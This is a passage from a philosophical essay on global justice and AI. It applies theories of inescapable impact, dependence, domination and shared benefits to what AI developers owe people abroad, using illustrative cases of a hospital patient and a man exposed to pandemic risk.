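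What kind of condition the basic structure is depends on why it matters, and Rawls gives more than one reason. Robert Nozick held that any distribution reached through fair exchanges from a fair start is itself fair. Rawls replies that many fair exchanges can gradually create conditions in which later exchanges are no longer fair. The traders cannot foresee or prevent this by themselves, so society needs institutions that keep correcting those conditions. Abizadeh argues that, on this reasoning, the basic structure is an instrumental condition, a means of achieving justice. People who already interact without one have a duty to build it, and if a fully just global structure is impossible, they should still use whatever second-best arrangements would improve matters. Requiring the structure to exist first would favour the status quo, because people who had never set up fair rules for their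 dealings would owe each other less for that reason.

Rawls's point about exchanges has a close parallel in AI safety. A hundred releases might each be defensible and add only a little to what an attacker can do, yet together make hospitals and power grids much easier to attack. No single developer could prevent this by being careful. If such cumulative effects are a reason for common institutions within an economy, they seem to be a reason for common institutions between countries too.

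Rawls also says that the basic structure matters because of its profound and pervasive effects on people's lives. Abizadeh calls the view based on this claim the pervasive impact theory. On this theory, if a society's main institutions deeply affect someone's life chances, that person falls within the scope of justice, whether or not they take part in those institutions. Abizadeh describes two societies that exchange no goods, money or people. One pollutes the air and poisons the lakes downstream, which poisons the other's food chain. The two societies do not cooperate or even interact in the usual sense, yet the people downstream plainly have a complaint. Emeka, who buys nothing from A's developer and sends it no data, is in much the same position.

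The pervasive impact theory also makes it harder to exempt companies from principles of justice. G. A. Cohen asked why, if effects on people's lives are what matter, these principles should apply to institutions but not to personal choices with similar effects. Rawls could say that institutions do the job better and leave individuals free to get on with their lives, but Abizadeh points out that this answer belongs to the theory that treats the basic structure as a means. On the pervasive impact theory, a company's decision to release a model could be a matter of justice in its own right, because it might change as many lives as a new law.

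Abizadeh, however, concludes that duties of economic equality are global. His pollution example more directly supports a weaker conclusion, that the people downstream can demand that the polluters stop and clean up, however rich or poor either society is. To show that the polluters must also share their income, one would have to add that deep effects on people's life chances give them a claim to equal chances. A statist can reject that premise and still condemn the pollution.

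### Pogge, Moellendorf and a test

Thomas Pogge, another critic of Rawls, compares nationality with class and race in *Realizing Rawls* (1989). He is concerned with institutional inequalities that are "inescapable and present from birth". A newborn has chosen neither her country nor the rules of the world economy, so she cannot have forfeited anything by a bad decision. For most people, emigration is not a realistic remedy later.

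Darrel Moellendorf thinks that people owe each other duties of egalitarian justice when they belong to an association that meets four conditions. The association must be fairly strong, meaning that it lasts, operates under institutional rules and regularly affects important interests. Membership must be largely involuntary. The association must supply a significant part of the background rules of its members' public lives, and people must be able to change its norms. Moellendorf argues that the global economy meets all four conditions.

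Exposure to frontier AI probably does not meet Moellendorf's conditions, at least for someone in Emeka's position. The possibility that a model will help to cause a pandemic does not give him and Ana common background rules. This could change if governments and banks in many countries came to use a few companies' models to decide benefits, credit and contracts. Even then, Moellendorf's conditions would settle only who has a claim to equality. Claims to safety do not depend on how strong the association is or whether it is a source of rules, because the people downstream have a good complaint without belonging to any association with the polluters. Two of his requirements do apply to safety. The people affected must have had no real choice, and other people must be able to do something about the cause.

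With the size and likelihood of the harm added, this gives a usable test. It has four parts:

- **Severity:** how badly the effect would damage the person's life, health or basic security.
- **Probability:** how likely the effect is, on the evidence available before the decision.
- **Cost of avoidance:** what the person would have to give up to stay clear of it.
- **Human control:** whether the people whose duty is in question could prevent the effect or make it less likely.

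Strictly speaking, whether an effect is inescapable depends only on how hard it is to avoid. The other parts determine whether it is serious enough, and sufficiently within someone's power, to create a duty. People cannot easily avoid reading text that a model wrote, but this is rarely serious enough to create one. An asteroid strike would be serious enough and impossible to avoid, but no AI developer could prevent it.

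| | Dev, if the developer withdraws the model | Emeka, if the model helps someone start a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | High: his treatment may stop | Extreme: he may die |
| Probability | Fairly high over several years | Low and disputed |
| Cost of avoidance | Too high for Dev, lower for his hospital before it came to rely on the model | Too high for Emeka and mostly too high for his government |
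| Human control | High: the developer can give notice or keep the old model running | High before release, very low once the weights are public |

Both men pass, but for different reasons and with different results. Developers routinely retire old models, so the danger to Dev is fairly likely, and a few months' notice might remove most of it. The danger to Emeka is much less likely, but the developer has to deal with it before release. His government can store vaccines and protective equipment, which would make a pandemic less deadly but would not let him escape it. Dev's case depends heavily on whether the hospital could have kept an alternative, which raises questions about vulnerability and exit that do not apply to Emeka.

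### Small risks to very many people

Emeka's case also shows that people can apply the test either to each person's risk or to the total expected harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million of the world's 8 billion people. If everyone is equally exposed, Emeka's own chance of dying is about 1 in 8 million, and people accept larger risks every day. But the expected toll is 1,000 deaths. A developer that looked only at each person's risk could conclude that it owed nobody much, while one that looked at the total would see an urgent reason to wait.

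Moral philosophers disagree about adding up small risks in this way. Some think a complaint must belong to a particular person and can be no stronger than the risk to that person. Others think it would be absurd to ignore 1,000 expected deaths because the risk to each person is small. The disagreement has less effect on basic precautions than it might seem. A safeguard that costs each user a few pence may be reasonable even measured against a very small risk, and Emeka can object to the policy of taking such risks as well as to a single release. If developers made 1,000 releases of this kind, the chance of at least one such pandemic would be nearly 10%.

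Those numbers are also relevant to the complaint that functionalists confuse isolated events with relationships. On this view, justice regulates continuing relations, such as those between people who live under the same laws, and a single accident between strangers does not create such a relation. This is plausible for economic equality, since a collision at sea does not oblige the ships' owners to equalise their crews' wages.

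It is much less plausible for harm. Huber draws on a distinction between creating a duty and activating one that already exists. Someone who steps in front of another person makes that person's existing duty not to harm people relevant to the encounter, but does not create a new duty. A release that puts Emeka at risk can likewise activate the developer's existing duty not to harm him, so the two need no earlier relationship.

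A critic might then ask what the functional criterion adds, if the duty not to harm people is already owed to everyone. The criterion identifies the people whose safety a particular developer has to consider, and it gives states a reason to set common rules where separate precautions are not enough, though it adds no new basic duty. The same few companies also keep making frontier releases, so someone whom each release exposes to the same kind of danger is in a continuing relation with the industry, even if he never hears of it and no disaster ever happens.

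### When nearly every act affects someone

A more common objection is that a criterion based on effects includes too many people. A good harvest in one country lowers prices for farmers in another, and a popular film changes what people wear in distant countries. If being affected were enough to create duties of justice, everyone would owe them to nearly everyone else about nearly everything.

The test excludes most of these cases, because the effects are minor or easy to avoid, but not all of them. Suppose a freelance writer in Emeka's country loses her living because publishers start using A's model. The loss is severe and was fairly likely, she can't avoid it without changing profession, and the developer could have prevented it by not releasing the model. She meets every condition of the test, yet few people think she was entitled to have the release stopped for her sake. Ordinary competition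 ruins businesses too, and people do not normally count that as a wrong.

So passing the test shows that someone's interests deserve consideration, but a further argument is needed to show what they can demand. Emeka has a strong claim that a developer should not carelessly expose him to a deadly disease. The writer might have a claim to retraining or to some of the money the model earns, but it would concern how people share the gains and losses of economic change, which is part of the dispute between statists and cosmopolitans about equality. People can disagree about the writer's claim while agreeing about Emeka's. Including too many people is a harder problem for theories of voting, since one cannot give people votes in proportion to the care they are due.

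### Could a better state take over a worse one?

The best-known objection to functionalism about territory concerns annexation. If good government entitles a state to its territory, a state that governs well might be entitled to take over one that governs badly. In what Taylor calls an ideal takeover, one state gains control of another's territory without violence or threats, respects everyone's rights and then governs justly. Most people still think this is wrong, and international law forbids it.

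How much the objection damages functionalism depends on how well a state must perform to have the right to rule. On what Taylor calls the maximising version, the state that would govern best has that right, which seems to invite takeovers. On the threshold version, a sufficiently just state has a right to be left alone, even by a state that would govern better. But it is hard to know where to set the threshold. If it is high, most states in history fall below it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Morocco, which presumably did not respect human rights when France colonised it, and so would have had no territorial rights for France to violate. If the threshold is low, and a state only has to keep order, it protects governments that commit terrible crimes against their own people.

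Kant opposed annexation. He compared a state to a tree with its own roots, which nobody may graft onto another tree. Miller argues that Kant's modern followers can explain why he was right only by appealing to people's actual support for their government or to a national identity, which they wanted to avoid. Stilz would say that Russia could not gain a right to Estonia by governing it well, because Estonians have occupancy rights and a history of self-government, and an enlarged Russia would not be a legitimate state for them. Mikalsen argues that a functionalist can explain why annexation is wrong and still treat past wrongs as irrelevant to who has the right to rule today.

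Taylor drops the assumption that a state either has the full right to rule or has none. He compares states to individuals, who lose some of their protection against force when they threaten others, but only in proportion to the threat. An unjust state might likewise lose its right not to face economic sanctions but keep its right not to be occupied. Interference may still be wrong when the state has lost its right against it, for instance because it would do too much harm to third parties. This account handles moderately unjust states well. Proportionality alone would not protect the people of an extremely unjust state from permanent annexation, and Taylor adds a separate argument that an occupying power must restore their political independence.

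The takeover objection does little to weaken the claim that A's developer owes safety to Emeka. The objection targets a theory of who may rule, whereas the inescapability test concerns who has a claim to protection. A lifeguard can have a duty to rescue swimmers without having any right to run their lives. The objection would become relevant if A's government claimed authority over AI in other countries because it had the best experts. Their skill would be a good reason for A to share its findings and offer help, but it would not entitle A to govern people who had never accepted its authority.

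Taylor's idea of proportionate interference may even help the people at risk. If A allowed a developer to put foreigners in serious danger, it would lose some of its claim to be left alone in regulating AI. Other states could first demand the developer's test results and, if A refused, restrict trade in the developer's products. Whether they could do more would depend on how grave the danger was and how their response would affect people like Ana and Ben, who did not create the danger.

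## Dependence as a ground of duty

Dev's hospital has a contract with A's developer, but Dev does not. Nobody promised him anything, and he may not know which company's model reads his scans. In the 1980s Robert Goodin argued that agreements matter because they lead people to rely on one another, and that people often rely on others without any agreement. He therefore rejected the view that special responsibilities come only from promises and agreements. On that view, the developer would owe the hospital whatever the contract required, but would owe Dev no more than it owes any stranger.

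### Vulnerability and promises

Almost everyone accepts special responsibilities to family, friends, clients and compatriots. The traditional explanation is that people take these on voluntarily. Goodin (1985), in *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities*, objects that this explanation limits responsibilities too much, because anyone makes commitments to only a limited range of people. Parents, for example, owe care to a child they never planned to have. Goodin holds that the child's vulnerability creates this responsibility.

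*Promises and Contracts*, a commentary on Goodin, explains how he answers the apparent counterexample of promises, which bind people who chose to make them. Someone who hears a promise begins to depend on it, and the speaker betrays her by breaking it. Voluntary commitments therefore create obligations because they make people vulnerable, and there are many other ways to make a person vulnerable.

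Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) builds a general theory on this idea. According to *The Vulnerability Principle*, a summary of the book, people acquire special responsibilities to protect others to the extent that those others are vulnerable to their choices or dependent on them. A person is always vulnerable to a particular agent and a particular threat. Dev, for example, is vulnerable to the developer for the reading of his scans and to an electricity company for the hospital's power. The principle covers omissions as well as actions, so the developer cannot escape responsibility by saying that it would only be ending a service.

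The ability to help matters as well as the need for help. When a passenger on a plane stops breathing, the responsibility falls mainly on those who know how to resuscitate him. In Dev's case, only the developer can keep its model running, so the responsibility falls mainly on the developer.

### The patient on nobody's list

Goodin (1988) points out in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* that a state may do several things to its citizens that it may not do to foreigners, although most people assume that a special relationship always entitles someone to better treatment. It may conscript them, tax them while they live abroad, or let a factory's fumes damage their health. When he wrote, American law capped the liability of nuclear reactor operators at $560 million, but international law would not have accepted that cap for Canadian victims if a reactor in Detroit had contaminated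 Canada. So duties not to harm can be stricter toward foreigners, even though duties to help are usually stronger among compatriots.

One explanation is that a state is a club for mutual benefit, whose members accept burdens in return for advantages that outsiders don't get. Goodin rejects it because such a club would admit foreign workers who contribute and expel citizens whose disabilities mean they will always receive more than they contribute. States often deny these workers full membership, and they keep the disabled citizens, as most people think they should.

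He proposes instead that citizenship divides up the general duties everyone has to everyone else, much as a hospital gives each patient one doctor rather than a tiny share of every doctor's attention. The assignment is often an accident of history, but it is supposed to give everyone a protector who can do the job. If a state has too few resources for the people in its care, others should help it or share out the resources differently.

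Goodin imagines a hospital that admits a patient without assigning him to a doctor. The patient keeps his claim to treatment, because all the hospital's doctors become responsible for him. Likewise, all states are responsible for refugees and for people whose own states cannot or will not protect them. Until these people have a protector, Goodin adds, it is wrong for other states to press their own citizens' claims hard at these people's expense.

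Dev's government can tell his hospital to keep a backup, but it cannot make a foreign company continue running a model. No one has been assigned that task on Dev's behalf. Saying that all states are responsible for him doesn't help much, since each can wait for another to act, as the hospital's doctors might. But Goodin also says that if only one person can save a drowning swimmer, the general duty of rescue falls on her without anyone appointing her. The developer is in a similar position. *Two approaches to stakeholder identification* (2004) applies the idea of assigned duties to companies, and rejects the claim that they have obligations only to groups with which they have a particular relationship.

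A nationalist such as Miller could complain that Goodin treats compatriots as an administrative category. Goodin accepts that people feel attached to their nations, but he treats this as a reason to draw borders in one place rather than another. A nationalist who gives attachment more weight can still agree that somebody has to look after the patient everyone overlooked.

### Power that nobody checks

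Suppose the developer treats Dev's hospital well for twenty years. It never withdraws the model without warning or raises the price unfairly. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which began in ancient Rome, think the hospital could still have a complaint.

In Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *What Is Republicanism?* (2024), the philosopher Philip Pettit explains republicanism through the example of a slave whose master never interferes with him. The slave can do as he likes, but only because his master allows it, so he is not free. Republicans call this domination, which means being subject to someone else's unchecked power, however kindly that person uses it. A citizen is free because the law protects her in the choices that are central to human life.

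The historian Quentin Skinner, quoted in Enroth's *On the Uses of Republican Theory*, describes a similar ideal for states. A free state acts on the will of its own citizens and does not depend on anyone else's. Laborde and Ronzoni argue in *What is a Free State?* that globalisation has given both states and non-state actors new opportunities to dominate states. A company whose AI model runs a country's hospitals could be one of those non-state actors.

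A duty not to harm requires the developer to use its power carefully. The republican argument adds a duty to limit that power, either by reducing it or by putting it under rules that someone else can enforce. A promise of good behaviour is not enough if the developer can withdraw it at will. A contract with a notice period is better if the hospital can enforce it in court. The developer could also leave a copy of the model with a trusted third party, who could run it if the developer stopped.

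A's government also has power over Dev, because it can order the developer to end his access. The United States has lifted the export controls that led to the loss of access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, but its Commerce Department can still withdraw access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

If the hospital has let its radiologists go since buying the model, the developer can now, by refusing to sell, take away care that patients would otherwise receive. Before the sale, it could only have declined to improve that care. So even though a shop that closes does not dominate its former customers, and the hospital got by before it bought the model, the refusal could still be interference.

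The republican complaint about domination is strongest when one person's power over another is unchecked, concerns something important and is hard to escape. Not all power meets these conditions. A surgeon has great power over an unconscious patient but need not dominate him, because she answers to courts and a medical board, and he could usually have chosen another surgeon. How important the matter is and how hard the power is to escape are partly questions of fact.

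### Measuring dependence

*Why Dependence Grounds Duties of Trade Justice* (Ó Laoghaire, 2020) distinguishes weak from strong dependence. Dependence is weak if the goal is minor, as when someone needs materials for a doghouse and only one nearby shop sells them, or if there are alternatives, as when someone buys food from one of several shops. Dependence is strong when one supplier has the only medicine that keeps someone alive. In that case, there is a weighty presumption that the supplier should keep providing the medicine if the burden is not excessive.

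Ó Laoghaire uses this idea to explain what trading states owe each other. The more a state needs its partners in order to look after its own people, the more they owe it. Their duties include offering fair terms and giving it a say in setting them. They do not amount to a general demand for equal wealth, because each state keeps its special duties to its own inhabitants. A statist could therefore accept many of them.

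His distinction suggests measuring how important the good is, how well substitutes could replace it, and how much leaving would cost and how long it would take. The one-sidedness of the dependence is also worth measuring, because it affects whether the dependent party can protect itself. The figures for Dev's hospital are invented.

| Part of dependence | What to measure | Dev's hospital |
|---|---|---|
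| Importance | What people lose if the supply stops | 2,500 of its 4,000 monthly scans go unread |
| Substitutes | How well the best alternative works | It finds 85% of urgent problems, against 95% for the present model |
| Cost and time of exit | Money and months needed to switch | $1 million and six months |
| One-sidedness | What each side loses if they part | The hospital loses most of its scanning service, the developer 0.001% of its revenue |

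Suppose 2% of scans show a problem that needs urgent treatment. The 2,500 scans left unread each month would include about 50 urgent cases. If the developer withdrew the model without warning, and the hospital took six months to switch, doctors would diagnose about 300 urgent cases late. If the hospital started switching as soon as it received notice, four months' notice would reduce that number to 100, and six months' notice would reduce it to zero. There would be about 50 late diagnoses for each month that switching took beyond the notice period.

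Notice would not improve the alternative. About 80 of the 4,000 scans each month would be urgent cases. The present model finds 76 of them and the alternative would find 68, so the hospital would miss eight more every month until it found something better. To prevent that, the developer would have to keep the present model available or help improve the alternative.

One-sidedness has more to do with power than with the size of the loss. The hospital pays $200,000 a year to a company with revenue of $20 billion, so it cannot win better terms by threatening to leave. Ó Laoghaire imagines that the United States ends its embargo on Cuba and comes to buy 55% of Cuban exports, mostly sugar, while Cuba remains a minor trading partner. The United States could then press Cuba for domestic reforms. It could also do great damage unintentionally, for example by taxing sugary drinks or giving Brazil better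 access to the American market. The developer could harm the hospital through similar neglect if it retired a model that few of its large customers still used.

Adding the parts of dependence into one score would be misleading. If ten good suppliers sell a vital product, a buyer depends only weakly on any one of them but, as Ó Laoghaire points out, still depends strongly on the market as a whole. If a hospital could switch between three models but all three developers were in A, one order from A's government could stop them all. An assessment of dependence therefore has to consider where suppliers are and who controls them, as well as how many there are.

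### Where AI computing is and who owns it

Large models run on specialised chips, called AI accelerators, in data centres. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) examines a country's control over this computing at three levels: how much of it is on the country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of those that supply the chips. The study covers nine public cloud providers, which rent computing to outside customers and together have about 70% of the world market.

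ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, interconnected data centres. Of these regions, 132 had AI accelerators, spread across 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries had infrastructure for training AI, and nine did not. More than 150 countries had no accelerators from the cloud providers counted. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) uses names from a similar census for the three groups: a "Compute North" that can develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mainly run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity.

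Control of data centres is more concentrated than their location, because one company can own data centres in many countries. The researchers quoted by ITPro say that European cloud providers are significant in their own region but not globally. The figure Türk gave for five technology companies' share of AI computing also suggests that control is concentrated. Hawkins and colleagues find that whether a country has "compute sovereignty" depends on the level examined.

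Each level protects against a different danger. A local data centre would help Dev's hospital if an undersea cable broke, but not if the centre's foreign owner decided to leave or had to obey a foreign government. Local ownership would help with both. The chips might still come from abroad, but if a supplier stopped selling new ones, the installed ones would usually keep working, so the country would have longer to adapt.

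The count leaves out data centres that companies and governments keep for their own use, and it counts every region equally, though one may contain far more chips than another. It is therefore better evidence of which countries have nothing to rent locally than of how much the others have. It also covers only computing, not models. A country with many data centres still could not run A's model without its weights, and a hospital that used an openly published model might need little hardware.

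Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI now sell products that promise more independence. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these products can increase domestic control over computing, data and the local use of models, but often only reconfigure existing arrangements. For instance, a hospital could keep its patients' records in its own country and still need a foreign company's updates.

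No country is fully self-sufficient in AI, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, so complete independence is probably the wrong goal. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that countries pool enough computing to be able to reverse their dependence if they had to. If such a pool let Dev's hospital switch in two months instead of six, it would prevent 200 of the 300 late diagnoses even if the developer gave no notice.

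### Emeka, who relies on nothing

Emeka would score zero on every line of the hospital's table because no model provides anything he needs, so he has nothing to replace or leave. The same is true of many people in the "Compute Desert". If dependence were the only ground of duty, the people with the least AI would have the weakest claims to safety, even though a pandemic would affect them too.

Goodin's principle includes Emeka, because he is vulnerable to the developer's choices even if he never relies on its services. Ó Laoghaire's definition could also include him, since under it one person can depend on another not to inflict a threatened harm. But if dependence covers every such case, it no longer distinguishes Emeka from Dev, even though they need different things. Since the inescapability test already covers Emeka, it is simpler to treat dependence as one sufficient ground of duty among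 several, as Ó Laoghaire treats grounds in general.

Keeping the two apart also makes it easier to see when Dev's and Emeka's claims conflict. Suppose the developer discovers that the model Dev's hospital uses could help someone make a dangerous virus. Emeka's safety is a strong reason to withdraw the model at once, but Dev needs six months. Dev's claim would not justify leaving the model open to everyone, but it would be a good reason to keep a restricted version running for hospitals, if the developer could do that safely.

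### Dependence by choice

The hospital chose to buy the model and may have saved money by keeping no backup. A more careful hospital would have paid for a backup and, because it depended less on the model, would have a weaker claim on the developer. Grounding duties in dependence therefore seems to reward carelessness. Barry's view of trade suggests a similar objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he denied that freely undertaken trade creates duties of fair play.

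A follower of Goodin would reply that people should rescue a swimmer even if he was foolish to swim so far out. Besides, the hospital's managers made the decision, not Dev. His claim to continued treatment should not disappear because other people planned badly.

Ó Laoghaire leaves open whether voluntary dependence creates different duties. One reasonable answer is that choice should matter more to who pays than to whether patients are protected. The developer should give notice, which only it can do, and the hospital should pay the $1 million to switch. The developer should pay more if it encouraged the hospital to dismiss its radiologists or made its records hard to move. This arrangement gives the hospital little to gain from being careless, because it would still pay most of the cost.

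The choice to rely on AI may also become less free over time. If most hospitals in a country adopt AI and medical schools train fewer radiologists, a new hospital may have no realistic way to manage without it. Nath notes that people mostly cannot avoid their state's institutions, and she thinks this helps explain why fellow citizens have claims on one another that friends or classmates do not.

### Suppliers who stay away

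If selling to Dev's hospital creates expensive duties, the developer may decide not to sell. The hospital brings in $200,000 a year. If keeping an old model running for it cost $2 million a year, no sensible developer would accept the contract. The duty would then leave Dev with no model at all, and it is hard to say that the developer owes him something that makes him worse off. Poor countries would probably suffer most, because their hospitals can pay the least.

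This is a strong argument against imposing the most expensive duties on a single seller, but a much weaker one against imposing cheap ones. Developers usually plan when to retire a model, so telling customers six months earlier costs them little. American law already requires the makers of many important medicines to tell the regulator six months before they stop production, if they can. But America is a rich market, and a company has less reason to accept such a rule for the sake of a small hospital abroad.

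Sharing the cost would make the more expensive duties easier to meet. If 500 hospitals needed the same old model, $2 million a year would come to $4,000 each, or 2% of what Dev's hospital already pays. Governments could cover that for the poorest hospitals. Ó Laoghaire similarly argues that when a supplier might otherwise fail someone who strongly depends on it, other people may have to help the supplier continue.

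The duties could also grow with dependence. If a developer lets a hospital try a model for a month while the radiologists still read every scan, it may owe no more than an honest account of how well the model works. It would not owe long notice of withdrawal until the hospital could no longer do the work without the model, and by then the developer would have had years of income from the contract.

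## Duties owed to everyone, and theories that combine several grounds

Citizenship, residence, dependence and exposure each link one person to another, and someone without the link has no claim on that ground. Some philosophers think everyone has a claim to a fair share of goods and opportunities simply because they are human. This goes further than the cosmopolitanism of Beitz and the early Pogge, who argued from the trade and institutions that people in different countries already share.

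### Two societies that never meet

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a passage in which Simon Caney imagines two societies, one prosperous and one extremely poor, that know of each other but have no dealings. He compares two people, one from each society, who have the same abilities and needs. The person in the prosperous society gets far more, although she works no harder. Caney can find nothing that entitles her to more and attributes the difference to the luck of living where she does. He therefore thinks it is unfair, even though neither society has done anything to the other.

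Pablo Gilabert, who calls his view "humanist egalitarianism", reaches a similar conclusion by asking what people could reasonably reject. He argues that people have reason to reject a worldwide distribution that gives them less access to important advantages than others have. Tan, in a 2012 book, begins with the respect that states demand for their borders and sovereignty. He argues that outsiders owe that respect only if they could not reasonably reject the global order behind it, and he thinks they can reject an order that turns arbitrary facts about people into advantages for some of them. The encyclopedia treats the three views together, but Tan's argument seems to need slightly more than Caney's, because it concerns an order that people live under, and Caney's two societies do not share one.

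Gosepath, in *The Global Scope of Justice* (2001), puts the burden of proof on anyone who divides goods unequally. Because everyone deserves equal respect, an unequal division needs reasons that all those concerned could accept, and if there are none, only an equal division is legitimate. This is only a presumption, so a fair exchange, for example, could justify an unequal result. Gosepath rejects the idea that only people who help to produce goods have a claim to them, since it would exclude some disabled people, children and future generations. He also distinguishes injustice from misfortune by asking whether people could correct the situation, not whether they caused it.

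By this reasoning, A's developer could not dismiss Emeka on the grounds that it never made his country poor. It would have to justify his going without what its model makes possible. The cost of building the model, or the danger that someone would misuse it, might be a sufficient reason.

### The diamonds of Atlantis

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a second version of the Atlantis example, which it credits to Blake, against Caney. Suppose the rest of the world has become fully just, by whatever standard the reader prefers, and Atlantis then rises from the sea. Every Atlantean owns a few diamonds and is therefore much richer than the average person elsewhere. On Caney's view, the Atlanteans ought to share the diamonds, although they took them from nobody. It also seems odd that a just world would become unjust because its inhabitants learned that someone else is better off.

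Gosepath's test for injustice makes this less odd. While Atlantis is under the sea, nobody can change the difference in wealth, so it is only good or bad luck. Once ships can reach the island, people can change it, and it makes sense to ask whether they should. This reply explains how contact could matter to someone who thinks that duties of equality need no earlier relationship, but it does not show that the Atlanteans must share.

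Caney's example and the Atlantis example have the same structure, yet many people who find Caney's persuasive would let the Atlanteans keep their diamonds. This is probably because one of Caney's societies is extremely poor, whereas the just world that Atlantis joins presumably leaves nobody in desperate need. If Caney's poorer society had good schools and hospitals but smaller houses, its members would have a much weaker complaint. Much of the force of his example may therefore come from poverty rather than inequality. A humanitarian duty, which even Nagel accepts, would explain that part.

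The diamond example is therefore good evidence against the claim that inequality between strangers is unjust in itself, but not against duties that don't depend on comparing people's shares. If the Atlanteans surfaced hungry, other people should feed them. If they had no immunity to common diseases, the first sailors to land would have to take care not to infect them, even though the two peoples had never shared an institution. We can also learn little from the example about things that are easier to share than diamonds. Someone who gives away a diamond no longer has it, but if the Atlanteans knew how to cure a disease, they could publish the method and go on using it.

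### What Emeka could claim from a harmless model

Theories based on being human and theories based on inescapable effects cover the same five people for different reasons, and they differ about what Emeka can claim. Suppose A's developer builds a model that is certainly safe. Nobody can misuse it, the developer sells it only in A, and A's companies do not use it to take customers from companies in Emeka's country. Emeka then has no claim based on inescapable effects, because the model does not affect him. He keeps any claim he has as a human being, so if the model designs a cheap treatment for a disease common in his town, he can ask why he should not have it.

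A functionalist might answer that being left out is also an effect. That usually stretches the word too far, since Emeka is no worse off than if nobody had built the model. But if drug companies stopped making his current medicine because the new treatment sold better in A, he would lose something through other people's decisions and could do little to prevent it.

The two theories also imply different duties for a developer. A developer can meet every claim based on inescapable effects by not building the model, but this would not meet a claim to share the benefits. If the benefits would be large, that claim may even be a reason to build faster. Emeka might want the developer to delay because he could die in a pandemic, but also to hurry because he could use the treatment.

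### Claims to share the benefits

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including advanced AI. They treat this claim as separate from the right to a say and from the control of risks. One of their examples is the obstetric forceps, which the Chamberlen family of London developed in the early 1600s and kept secret for more than three generations. Other doctors got forceps only after a Flemish surgeon publicly demonstrated his own version in 1723. Volvo, by contrast, let every carmaker use its 1959 seat belt without paying royalties. The women who died for lack of forceps seem to have had a complaint, even though the Chamberlens left them no worse off than if nobody had invented the instrument.

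Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer five arguments, of which three need no prior relation between the developer and the person who benefits:

- **Human rights:** people have a claim to technology when they need it for essentials such as food, health care and education. This is a strong claim, but it ends once everyone has the essentials. They also think that most present uses of AI are not yet necessary in this way.
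- **Beneficence:** people ought to do something extraordinarily good when it would cost them little. This applies to any benefit and has no upper limit. The obvious objection is that frontier models are very expensive to build, to which they reply that the cost is small relative to the possible gains.
- **Birthplace:** a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a high-income country. Fairness gives people who had better luck a reason to use technology to narrow such gaps. This is close to Caney's argument, and the same people will reject it.

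The remaining two arguments depend on relations. The first is that developers use knowledge built up over millennia, along with public education, minerals and the work of data labellers, so those who contribute should get something back. A farmer on a remote island, however, may have contributed nothing that anyone could identify. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can trace all the contributions, so it is more practical to share the benefits with everyone. They add that some philosophers also think humanity owns natural resources in common. The second is the familiar argument from the coercive rules of the global economy, an argument that statists reject.

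The five arguments all support a claim, but they differ widely in how much they support. The human rights argument requires enough for a decent life, and the argument from contributions requires a fair return. The argument from birthplace provides no clear reason to stop short of equal chances. Together, they support a minimum duty for owners of AI to use it to help people in severe need when they can do so cheaply. Above that minimum, statists and cosmopolitans still disagree about equality.

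Money may also be a poor way to share the benefits. If A's developer made $8 billion a year in profit and divided it equally among the world's 8 billion people, Emeka would get one dollar a year. A reliable diagnostic service in his local clinic could be worth far more to him. But access alone would not satisfy everyone. Research ICT Africa's *Beyond fairness* (2026) raises the questions of who owns the infrastructure, who controls the data and who captures the value. Free access to a foreign model might not change any of the answers, and Emeka's clinic would then depend on the developer much as Dev's hospital does.

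### What people are able to do and be

The most developed attempt to apply a theory of global justice to AI uses capabilities, an idea from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. A capability is something a person is actually able to do or be, such as staying healthy or taking part in politics. Sen and Nussbaum prefer this measure to income because people differ in what they can do with the same resources. For example, a phone with a chatbot is of little use to someone who has no electricity or whose language the chatbot handles badly.

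Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, use Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities, which includes life, bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment. Justice requires that everyone reach a threshold level of each. They examine how AI affects people in low- and middle-income countries, and find harm at several points:

- **Mining:** tin extraction on the Indonesian islands of Bangka and Belitung has damaged farms, forests, reefs and fish stocks. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has reported smelters and refiners there among its suppliers.
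- **Data work:** workers in Kenya received less than $2 an hour to label violent and sexual material so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT safer.
- **Language:** people speak more than 7,000 languages, but over half of online content is in English, and tests in 2023 found that ChatGPT performed worse in languages with little digital text.

Sahebi and Formosa conclude that AI puts "downward pressure" on capabilities, often among people already near or below the threshold. They apply Nussbaum's principles for global institutions, including one that makes multinational companies responsible for promoting capabilities wherever they operate. Among other measures, they suggest that developers assess a system's effect on capabilities before deploying it in fields such as health care, and that countries agree on standards for data workers' pay, safety and mental health support.

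Their evidence establishes particular harms better than the overall effect. Evidence of "downward pressure" does not show how many people have fallen below a threshold, and Sahebi and Formosa admit that thresholds are hard to set. They also accept that AI will raise some people's capabilities. The results on language need rechecking with newer models. The approach is still useful for understanding the data workers' situation, because it assesses each capability separately. A wage may improve a worker's health and housing while the images she labels damage her emotional life. Measuring only her income would show a gain and miss that damage.

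Nussbaum's thresholds also avoid the diamond problem, because the Atlanteans can keep their wealth if everyone in the world is above every threshold. The theory applies to everyone but doesn't require equal shares, so a statist could accept much of it.

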